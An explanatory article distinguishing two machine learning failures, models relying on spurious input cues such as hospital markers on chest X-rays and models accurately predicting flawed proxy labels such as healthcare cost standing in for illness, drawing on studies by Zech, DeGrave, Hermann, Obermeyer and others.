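# Spurious input cues and flawed proxy labels: two different ways a machine learning model fails

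## What are the two failures?

A machine learning model finds patterns in recorded examples and uses them to make predictions about new cases. It can pass its developers' tests and still fail in use because of a problem with the inputs or the output labels. The model may rely on a spurious cue, which is an incidental feature of the input. It may also learn to predict the recorded label correctly when that label is a poor proxy for what the developers cared about. A well-known medical case illustrates each failure.

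A pneumonia classifier takes a chest X-ray and returns the probability that the patient has pneumonia. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained one on X-rays pooled from two hospital systems, one of which had far more pneumonia than the other. The images contained signs of where they were taken, including a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame, so a model could predict the diagnosis fairly well by recognising the hospital. The classifier did well on new images from the same two systems and worse on images from a third.

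*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. This care is meant for people with complex health needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's costs. It predicted costs well for both Black and White patients, but the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

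### Labels, targets and test data

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) describes an actuary working for a parole board that wants to release prisoners who will not reoffend. She has records of past parolees, with facts such as age and education that the board can know when it makes its decision. These facts are the *input features*, written X. The *recorded label*, written Y, is the value that the model learns to predict, which in her case is whether a court convicted the parolee again within five years. The *intended target*, written Y\*, is what the board wants to know, which is whether the person will reoffend. Her records cannot contain it, since some reoffenders escape arrest and courts convict some innocent people. Reconviction is therefore a *proxy label*, a recorded label that stands in for an intended target that is hard to measure.

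The same quantity can be both an input and a label. The health algorithm used a patient's costs from the past year as one of its inputs and the following year's costs as the label. Obermeyer and colleagues place the choice of label under "problem formulation", which means turning a vague concept into a variable in a dataset. Cost is a convenient label because insurers have records of it for every patient, while health has no single precise measure.

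Some gap between Y and Y\* is normal. If the gap is random, the errors tend to cancel out over many examples. *Label bias* is a systematic gap, and a model learns it along with the other patterns in the labels. Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, use the term more narrowly, for a proxy label whose relation to the target differs between groups of people. When the label is a consequence of the target, as reconviction is of reoffending, they call it biased if Y still depends on group membership A among people with the same Y\*. For example, if police patrol one district more heavily than another, then of two parolees who both reoffend, the one in the heavily patrolled district is more likely to be reconvicted (Y = 1), so the label is biased by this test.

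In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) created label bias by switching a chosen share of a disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones in the training data. They left the test data unchanged, so they could score the models against the original labels, which is rarely possible outside an experiment.

Training uses pairs of features X and labels Y, called the *training data*. A learning algorithm searches for a model m whose prediction Ŷ = m(X) agrees with Y as often as possible. Tschantz writes the ideal as Pr[Ŷ = Y] = 1. This formula leaves out the intended target Y\*, so training does not correct a difference between Y and Y\*.

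To check that a model has done more than memorise its examples, developers set some records aside as *held-out test data*. They usually choose these records at random, so the test cases come from the same sources as the training cases, in roughly the same proportions. A model that has only memorised its examples, a fault known as overfitting, does badly on the test cases. But a random split doesn't show how the model will do on cases from elsewhere. The mix of cases a model is used on is its *deployment distribution*, and it may differ from the training data in ways the developers never noticed. Zech and colleagues therefore use two kinds of test data: internal, from the hospital systems that supplied the training images, and external, from other hospitals. They also took the usual precaution against overfitting, which is to stop training when results on a separate set of internal images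 no longer improve. Their classifier's weakness on external images was a separate problem from overfitting.

Some models return a score R instead of a yes or no. Such a model has good *calibration* if the average outcome Y among cases given a score r equals r. If a calibrated model gives each patient in a group a 20 per cent chance of pneumonia, about one in five of them has it. In symbols, E[Y | R = r] = r, where E stands for the average.

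Calibration is relative to a particular outcome, so the same scores can be calibrated for one outcome but not another. Obermeyer and colleagues compared calibration across groups by testing whether Black and White patients with the same score had the same average outcome. Mhasawade and colleagues call this condition sufficiency. The health algorithm roughly met it when the outcome was cost and clearly failed it when the outcome was health.

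In reinforcement learning, a system learns by acting and receiving a numerical reward. The reward serves the same purpose as a label, and training increases it whether or not it measures what the designers want. When nobody can write a formula for good behaviour, developers often train a *reward model* on human judgements and use its scores to train another system. Those judgements are labels, so either failure can begin in the reward model.

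### The distinction

A model that relies on a spurious cue has learned from correct labels, but its rule does not reliably predict them in the deployment distribution. The second failure occurs when the training label is a flawed proxy for the intended target. The model's rule still predicts that label in deployment, but the label itself is wrong.

For the pneumonia classifier, Y was close to Y\*, but Ŷ agreed with Y much better at the hospitals in the training data than at the outside hospital. Comparing the classifier's answers with the recorded diagnoses at the outside hospital would therefore reveal mistakes. For the health algorithm, Ŷ continued to agree with Y, but Y was some distance from Y\*, so comparing the algorithm's scores with the following year's bills would reveal few errors.

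The pneumonia labels are only approximately right. For most of the X-rays, software had extracted them from radiologists' written reports, and such labels contain errors. Calling the label right means judging it close enough to the target that something else must explain the failure.

Whether a label is flawed and whether a cue is spurious also depend on what the designers intended. For the label, this is because their purpose defines Y\*. For cues, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that sorts photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a model can score well by using the background. The background is spurious if the designers want the model to classify by the bird, but if they wanted it to classify by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature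 and the plumage would be spurious. Steinmann and colleagues call a correlation spurious when it links the target to a feature that is irrelevant to solving the task in the intended way.

Other researchers define the word by stability. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls such features spurious because their correlation with the label tends to change when the data change. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), a paper on detecting such features inside image models, also attributes the danger to correlations that shift at deployment. The metal token is spurious under either definition, but the definitions disagree about a feature that is irrelevant to the task and still predicts the label wherever the model is used. A rule built on that feature keeps working in new settings, so irrelevance alone cannot identify the kind of failure seen in the pneumonia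 classifier. That failure can occur because the link between cue and label may not hold where the model is used.

### Three ambiguous words

Much of the confusion between the two failures comes from vocabulary, and "proxy" is the worst offender. It has three meanings.

A proxy can be a label that stands in for something else, as cost did for health. Mhasawade and colleagues use the word this way, as do Obermeyer and colleagues when they warn against convenient proxies for "ground truth".

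A proxy can also be an input feature that stands in for a cause the model cannot observe. In one set-up in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, a hidden factor U influences the label, and a visible feature Z, which the paper calls a proxy, copies U with some errors. The accuracy of the copy varies between sets of training data, and the final test reverses the copy but keeps the relation between U and the label unchanged. A model that relies on Z then misclassifies correctly labelled texts. Here the problem with the "proxy" is that the model relies on a spurious cue, whereas in the health case the same word suggests a flawed label.

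The third meaning comes from discrimination law and research on fairness, where a proxy is a feature that reveals a protected attribute such as race. The standard example is a zip code, which in a segregated country predicts a resident's race fairly well. Ceccon and colleagues define proxies as features that correlate with protected attributes, and they measure the strength of the proxies in a dataset by training a second model to guess the attribute from the other features. Browsing histories and names on résumés can reveal gender, for example. So deleting the race or gender column does not stop a model from using that information.

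Even within this meaning, the use of "proxy" is unsettled. Tschantz distinguishes between saying that zip code is a proxy for race in lending, which concerns what the feature could reveal, and saying that a credit model uses zip code as a proxy for race, which concerns what the model does with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* treats it as an open conceptual problem when and why a correlated trait should count as a proxy. Tschantz also notes that the legal scholar Deborah Hellman reverses the relation by studying protected traits that serve as proxies for something else.

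Some authors keep these meanings apart. Tschantz grants that using reconviction in place of reoffending could be called "proxying", but treats it as a different matter from the one he is studying. Mhasawade and colleagues, who study proxy labels, give a separate section to work in which analysts do not know people's race or sex and have to estimate it before they can check a model for fairness. When authors are less careful, advice such as "remove the proxy" is hard to follow. It means dropping an input if the proxy is a zip code, but if the proxy is a cost label, there is no input to drop and the developers have to find something else to predict. The health algorithm, for example, used a cost label and already excluded race from its inputs.

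"Shortcut" has a good definition, though people don't always follow it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. To illustrate this, the researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. Rules based on shape, the number of white pixels, or position would all have passed a test on similar pictures. The network had learned position, and it did no better than chance once the researchers moved the shapes around.

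By that definition, a shortcut always involves a spurious cue. But one of the failures Geirhos and colleagues use to introduce the idea is a network that predicts hiring decisions from résumés and favours men. If the employer's past decisions favoured men, the network has predicted its label correctly, and would continue to do so for next year's applicants to the same employer. The problem is that past decisions were a poor label for who deserved the job. It is safer to reserve "shortcut" for a rule that relies on spurious cues and scores well on tests resembling the training data.

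That narrower phenomenon has several other names. Steinmann and colleagues list "confounders" and "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to the questioner's facial expressions. Ye and colleagues add "dataset bias" and "simplicity bias".

"Bias" can refer to either failure, so calling a medical model biased against Black patients doesn't specify whether it misreads their scans or correctly predicts a number that understates how ill they are. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) uses "spurious bias" for a model's tendency to rely on spurious correlations, while Obermeyer and colleagues use "bias" for the racial gap that resulted from the choice of label. Ceccon and colleagues use "data bias" to cover label bias, features that reveal a protected attribute, and the underrepresentation of a group in the training set. "Measurement bias" is also used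 in connection with both failures. Steinmann and colleagues list it among the sources of spurious correlations, while Ceccon and colleagues discuss it as a way for labels to become skewed against a vulnerable group. "Inductive bias" is a neutral technical term for the assumptions that any learning method must make in order to generalise.

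## How does a model come to rely on an incidental cue?

Training rewards a model for matching the recorded label, so anything in the input that helps predict that label is useful, whether a cloudy patch in the lung or a metal token beside the shoulder. The learning algorithm has no information about which of these a doctor would accept as a reason for the diagnosis.

Several rules often fit the training data about equally well. The learning procedure then determines which rule the model ends up with, and it tends to favour cues that are easy to extract from the input.

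### Two hospitals

Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 correctly labeled X-rays to a training set. All of hospital A's X-rays have a marker in the corner, and 800 show pneumonia. Hospital B's X-rays have no marker, and 200 show pneumonia.

A rule that ignores the lungs and predicts "pneumonia" whenever the marker is present would be right for the 800 ill patients at hospital A and the 800 healthy patients at hospital B, or 1,600 out of 2,000 (80 per cent). Its accuracy on held-out X-rays from the same two hospitals would also be about 80 per cent.

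A third hospital puts the marker on every X-ray, and 20 per cent of its patients have pneumonia. The rule classifies every patient there as ill, so it is right about only 20 per cent of them. Pneumonia looks the same at this hospital as at the others, but the marker predicted it only because hospital A had more pneumonia patients than hospital B. That difference is no evidence of who is ill at the third hospital.

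A real model would usually combine the marker with other evidence. Suppose the lungs show a certain sign in 80 per cent of ill patients and 20 per cent of healthy ones, at every hospital. A rule based only on this sign is right 80 per cent of the time on the training data, the same as a rule based only on the marker. The best prediction for hospitals A and B uses both cues. By Bayes' rule, the chance of pneumonia is 94 per cent for a patient with both the marker and the sign, 50 per cent for a patient with just one, and 6 per cent for a patient with neither.

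At the third hospital, where everyone has the marker, this model estimates the risk at 94 per cent for patients with the sign and 50 per cent for those without it. The correct figures are 50 and 6 per cent. The model overestimates the risk for every patient there, even though it made the best possible use of its training data.

Medical studies usually report a model's *AUC*, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The combined model has an AUC of about 0.90 on the pooled X-rays from hospitals A and B, but only 0.80 within any single hospital. Patients at the same hospital either all have the marker or all lack it, so it can't help the model tell them apart.

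### Predictive cues and available cues

The example explains why a model would use the marker, but not why it might use it more than the statistics justify. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) studies this by separating two properties of a cue. *Predictivity* is how reliably the cue indicates the training label, and *availability* is how easily a model can extract the cue from the input.

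The researchers built artificial datasets in which every example had two hidden features, a "core" feature and a "shortcut" feature. The label y was +1 or −1, and the predictivity of a feature z was the probability that its sign matched the label, Pr[y = sign(z)]. The core feature had a predictivity of 0.9, and the shortcut's was the same or lower. The model's input was a list of 100 numbers that encoded both features. The researchers multiplied the shortcut by a larger factor than the core feature, which made the shortcut more available without changing its predictivity.

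The two features were correlated, so even an ideal classifier could make some use of the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore calculated how much an ideal classifier would rely on it and counted only the excess as bias. When the features were equally predictive, the trained networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut's advantage in availability was large enough, they relied on it even though it was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers and was larger in networks with nonlinear units, which almost all modern networks have, than in purely linear ones.

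A mathematical analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer supports the same conclusion. In a linear network, availability makes no difference. In a network with ReLU units, a common nonlinear type, the bias depends on the product aμ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. The network is biased towards the more available feature if that feature has the larger product. Predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 correspond to μ of about 1.28 and 1.04, so the less predictive feature has the larger product once its scale is more than about 1.24 times the other's. The proof assumes that the data contain little noise and replaces part of the network's formula with an approximation, so it is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

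In images, a cue can be more available because it takes up more space. Hermann and colleagues drew pictures containing a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and a standard image network favoured the larger shape even when that shape was less predictive. When they made the background more predictive in the training photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, accuracy on birds in front of the "wrong" background fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier. Accuracy recovered somewhat when they enlarged the bird, blanked out patches of the background or removed its colour.

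This fits what happens with X-rays, where a metal token is bright and looks much the same in every image, while pneumonia varies in shape and position. Zech and colleagues add that developers often shrink X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels to suit networks designed for ordinary photographs. Shrinking removes fine detail from the image of the lungs, which may lead a model to rely on other cues.

### Pneumonia across hospitals

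Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2 per cent at Mount Sinai, 1.2 per cent at the NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. A classifier trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

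The pooled AUC of 0.931 was misleading even for the hospitals that supplied the model's training data. The model's AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The pooled score was higher largely because the model could tell the hospitals apart, as in the two-hospital example. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

The comparison with Indiana is not conclusive by itself, since hospitals differ in many ways and only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. So the researchers ran a controlled experiment with five sets of 20,000 patients, each drawn half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. In every set, 5 per cent of the patients had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

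| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital carried no information about the diagnosis, the classifier did equally well at its training hospitals and in Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, the classifier's scores rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana, though Indiana had so few cases that the size of the fall is uncertain.

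The experiment also helps rule out bad labels as the explanation. Zech and colleagues' software labelled the Mount Sinai images more liberally, marking them positive even when a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. But the same labelling rules applied in all five sets, and the balanced set had almost no gap.

To find out how a network could recognise the hospital, the researchers trained a second one to do only that. It correctly identified the source of more than 99.9 per cent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heat maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the metal token. But when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 per cent certainty, so covering the token would have left many other clues, such as differences in image processing.

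These heat maps come from the network that identified hospitals, not from the pneumonia classifier. They show that the images contained information about the hospital that the classifier could have used, and the experiment with the five sets is the evidence that it did.

Training on data from a single hospital would not necessarily avoid the problem. Another network could tell images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards apart from those taken in its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent against 32.8 per cent). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency department's images with light and dark inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they went back and looked at the images.

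### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive images from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such detectors to see what they had learned.

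DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset combined 112,120 negative images from NIH with 408 positive ones that other researchers had gathered from scientific publications and websites. The second was meant to be cleaner, with positive and negative images from the same region of Spain. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. The average AUC was above 0.99 on held-out images from either training dataset, but the averages on images from the other dataset were 0.76 and 0.70. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the networks lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing.

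Simpler networks did no better, and neither did logistic regression, a linear method. The logistic regression took its inputs from a deep network that had already processed the images, so this result need not conflict with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear models are less biased. Even an ideal classifier has good reason to use a cue that predicts the label perfectly.

The researchers then looked for the cues with heat maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but frequently highlighted the left and right markers. The heat maps also highlighted arrows drawn on the images and the edges of the picture. Next, the researchers trained image-generating networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the reverse. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also frequently added or removed markers.

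The most direct evidence came from editing the X-rays by hand. In one example, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The detector's estimate of the chance of COVID-19 in the negative image rose from about one in a million to about one half. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the frame, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the predicted risk.

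DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the labels could explain the drop. The positive labels in the Spanish data came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have X-rays that look normal, so a detector could miss them even without relying on a spurious cue. But performance still dropped when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

In both the pneumonia and the COVID-19 studies, the labels were also broadly right at the new hospitals, so testing there exposed the failure. Such a test works only if the link between cue and label differs at the new site. DeGrave and colleagues found that, even at new hospitals, networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body. If either is related to COVID-19 at both sites, a detector that relies on it may still score well. Zech and colleagues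 describe a similar problem with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model could learn to detect the tube. It might do well on archived X-rays from any hospital but miss patients in the emergency department who have not yet been treated.

How people assemble a dataset affects which cues it contains. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for two cues, image sharpness and contrast. Both predicted the label in a public collection that computer scientists had assembled, but neither did in the other three, which medical professionals had curated. The test covered only those two cues, so the three medically curated collections may contain others.

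### Newer models

Larger models and larger datasets have not removed the problem. In pathology, developers now adapt *foundation models*, which are trained on very large collections of tissue images, to particular tasks. Medical centres stain and scan tissue differently, which leaves a recognisable signature in the images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten such models and found that the medical centre could be predicted from their internal representations more accurately than the type of cancer. When classifiers built on these models mistook one cancer for another, it was often because images from the same centre resembled each other. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer models, cites a later evaluation of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, in which none was fully robust to a change of centre.

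Some medical models perform nearly as well on external data as on internal data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies from 2022 to 2025, includes a prostate cancer detector whose AUC was 0.95 on internal data and 0.91 on external data, and a chest scan classifier whose AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.90. Six studies are too few to establish how common this is, but they show that a large drop is not inevitable.

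Language models can pick up incidental cues from the form of a sentence. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on simple facts such as the country a city belongs to. The facts were correct, but each subject area had its own grammatical pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech, so the pattern identified the subject area. The models were right 92 to 94 per cent of the time when questions used the usual pattern for their subject area. Accuracy fell to between 40 and 51 per cent when questions about the same facts used another subject area's pattern, and the largest model had the largest drop.

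The models also kept giving the expected answer when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites, so that the sentence no longer expressed the original relation. However, if the words were random but still followed the pattern, the models usually failed to give that answer.

Shaib and colleagues deliberately built the cue into this training data. They then tested for the same effect in models they had not fine-tuned, using a task that asks for the mood of short messages. OLMo-2's score fell from 85 to 48 per cent when the prompt used synonyms within a pattern from another subject. GPT-4o's results were similar. Llama 4 Maverick's were less consistent, as its score did not drop with synonyms but dropped a lot with opposites.

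Models that take both images and text can find cues in the text. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks of visual understanding and gave the questions to four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of the accuracy they had with the images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models they tested and, by more than 10 per cent on average, radiologists.

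This would happen even if all the benchmark's answers were correct, because the wording of the questions and the structure of the benchmark help to predict the answers. Like Zech and colleagues' ranking of patients by hospital, the result measures how accurate predictions can be when they use only incidental cues. It doesn't prove that the leading models ignore images when they have them.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested the difference between a cue being present in the data and a model using it. The study used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, but a model trained on the dataset may or may not rely on that pattern.

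To check for reliance, researchers had a language model rewrite sentences to remove a cue while keeping the meaning, then measured how much the classifier's prediction changed. They tested ten cues on two older text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, both trained on MNLI. BERT relied on nine of the ten and RoBERTa on six. Some cues made BERT more likely to predict contradiction but had no such effect on RoBERTa, although both had learned from the same sentences and labels.

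## How can a model fail by predicting its label accurately?

Unlike the pneumonia classifier, a model trained on a flawed proxy label can keep predicting its label well in new places and still lead users to wrong decisions.

The health algorithm is the best-documented case because Obermeyer and colleagues had data that outsiders rarely get. They had the algorithm's inputs and scores, knew which label the developers had chosen, and could link all of this to patients' medical records.

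### The programme and the algorithm

The algorithm helps to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes. These patients get dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments, which are expensive, so places are limited. Ideally, the places would go to the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is the difference between how a patient does in the programme and how the same patient would have done outside it, which is hard to predict because nobody can observe both. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so the algorithm only has to predict needs.

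The algorithm predicts the following year's total medical costs from a year of insurance claims. Its inputs include past costs, age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures and medications, but not race.

At the academic hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent information to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. In a 2023 Commonwealth Fund interview, *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, Obermeyer said that the hospital ran the algorithm three times a year and never considered patients in roughly the bottom half.

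### Two groups with different costs

Suppose patients in group 1 cost $1,000 a year for each chronic condition. Patients in group 2 cost only $600 per condition, because they get less treatment for the same illnesses. A model that predicts cost perfectly gives a score of $3,000 to both a group 1 patient with three conditions and a group 2 patient with five. Both predictions are correct, so more data or a better learning algorithm would not change them.

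Suppose each group has 100 patients with one condition, 100 with two, and so on up to six, and the programme accepts everyone with a predicted cost of at least $3,000. It accepts the 400 patients in group 1 who have three or more conditions, but only the 200 in group 2 who have five or six. The two groups are equally ill, yet group 2 gets only a third of the places.

Removing the patients' group from the model's inputs would not help if the inputs still included their diagnoses and past bills. A patient who had five conditions and cost $3,000 last year will probably cost about $3,000 again, whichever group they belong to.

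A model that predicted cost less accurately could do better here. If its only input were the number of conditions, its best estimate would be $800 per condition for everyone. That estimate would be too low for group 1 and too high for group 2, but equally ill patients would get equal scores. In this example, the information that improves the cost predictions also creates the gap in health.

### Costs and illness at the same score

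Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, using about 100,000 patient-years of records from 2013 to 2015. All were insured, most commercially and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. The table compares Black and White patients with equal scores.

| Outcome in the following year | Black patients | White patients |
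|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The costs differ by 3 or 4 per cent, but the number of chronic conditions differs by 26 per cent.

Chronic conditions vary in severity, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and vital signs. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol. The gap was 5.7 mmHg in systolic blood pressure and 0.6 percentage points in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. The researchers used earlier clinical research to estimate that gaps of this size imply differences in mortality of 7.6 per cent for blood pressure and 30 per cent for diabetes.

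The explanation is a difference in spending like the one between the two groups above. Annual spending was $1,801 lower for Black patients than for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. When the researchers also held the specific conditions constant, the difference was $1,144, so the mix of illnesses explains only part of it. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

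Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of it cannot be the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, time off work and childcare, and that discrimination and distrust of doctors also reduce the care Black patients receive. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

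Comparing average costs and scores alone would have hidden this. The Black patients in the sample cost 12 per cent more on average than the White patients ($8,442 against $7,540), and their average score was slightly higher. But they also had 58 per cent more active chronic conditions (an average of 1.90 against 1.20).

The count of chronic conditions is itself an imperfect measure of health. Doctors can only record the illnesses they find, so a patient who rarely gets care may have conditions missing from the data. If this happens more often to Black patients, the study underestimates the gap in illness.

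Doctors' decisions corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent when the researchers simulated enrolment by choosing patients at random within each percentile of the score.

### The rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent

The study's most quoted result is that removing the disparity would raise the share of automatically qualifying patients who are Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. These are percentages of the patients who qualify, although the paper's abstract could be misread as giving percentages of all Black patients.

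To calculate the second figure, the researchers took a White patient just above the 97th percentile and a Black patient just below it. If the Black patient had more chronic conditions, they gave that patient the White patient's place. They repeated the swap until the patients on either side of the threshold were equally ill.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives 46.5 per cent as the Black share of the highest-risk group after the label is changed from cost to illness. But that figure comes from a simulation that didn't involve training a new model. When Obermeyer and colleagues did retrain the model with a health label, the Black share rose by much less.

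We should expect that difference for two reasons. First, the swaps only replaced White patients with Black patients, so seriously ill White patients below the threshold stayed out. Ranking everyone by illness would let some of them in. Second, the simulation used the number of conditions that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm could know in advance. The figure therefore describes the size of the disparity at this hospital, but it is a poor forecast of what a better label would achieve.

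### Why cost seemed a reasonable label

Sick people generally need more care, and care costs money, so cost and illness are strongly correlated. Obermeyer said in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that cost data also summarises a patient's needs efficiently and needs no cleaning.

The industry had also adopted cost prediction as a standard. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Because training used the same kind of outcome, the evaluation couldn't detect a problem with it, though a developer could take a good result as independent confirmation that the product worked.

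Total cost is a doubtful label even for a health system whose only aim is to save money. The best argument for it is that saving money is one of the programme's aims, and the most expensive patients may offer the largest savings. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that this makes the choice reasonable, but they point out that care management reduces only some costs. It mainly prevents medical crises that lead to emergency visits and hospital stays, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A patient with an expensive planned operation may have few emergencies to prevent.

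### Tests on other data

The paper did not name the algorithm. Senator Wyden (2024), then chair of the Senate Finance Committee, identified its developer as Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. After finishing their study, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the company, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than the White patients. That total is hard to compare with the hospital's averages, but it means the disparity was not limited to one hospital. The company then worked with the researchers on a new label, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent.

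Optum was less accepting in public. In a statement quoted by Healthcare Finance News, it welcomed the researchers' "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost" but called their conclusions misleading, because the score was meant to be only one of many pieces of information used to select patients. The model did predict cost well, but the researchers' criticism was that cost is the wrong thing to predict. The use of other information would be a good defence if it corrected the scores. At the hospital in the study, the highest scorers qualified automatically and doctors changed little about who was selected, though other customers may have used the product differently.

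The same bias appeared in models trained on public data. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) used a nationally representative American survey to train models that predict who will have high medical expenses. There was a racial gap in health among the tenth of people with the highest predicted expenses. In the Commonwealth Fund interview, Obermeyer said that he and his colleagues had since examined similar algorithms at several private and government insurers, and that those predicting cost "were all biased". He gave no figures, so this is weaker evidence than the original study.

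In a later guide, the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer and his co-authors wrote that a wrong target was "far more common" than the other kind of algorithmic bias they had seen, and that an algorithm trained on a biased proxy will be biased "regardless" of its inputs. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes the passage.

One vendor's results do not fit that claim. Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, tested two models that their own firm, Milliman, sells for predicting the costs of Medicare patients. They compared 135,247 Black patients with the same number of White patients of similar ages. Among patients in the top 3 per cent of one model's scores, Black patients had an average of 21.5 chronic conditions and White patients had 21.7. The difference never exceeded 5 per cent in 10,000 random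 resamples of the data. The other model gave similar results.

Rode and Leida suggest that the models avoided the bias because they do not use past costs as an input and make little use of procedure codes. This could work as in the $800 estimate above, where a model without past bills could not learn that one group costs less. One small sign of this is that the first model overpredicted Black patients' costs by 2 per cent and underpredicted White patients' costs by 3 per cent.

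Another possible explanation is that cost was a better label for these patients. In the age-matched sample, Black patients had an average of 9.4 chronic conditions and cost $978 a month, while White patients had 9.3 and cost $915. These averages don't show the lower spending on equally ill Black patients that caused the problem at the hospital. If spending really was more equal, even a perfect cost predictor might have produced little disparity.

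The test can't separate the two explanations. It also relied on diagnoses in insurance claims, which Rode and Leida acknowledge would miss conditions that doctors never recorded. Still, "regardless" is too strong, because a cost label does not guarantee a racial gap of the same size in every population, and its effect can depend on the inputs.

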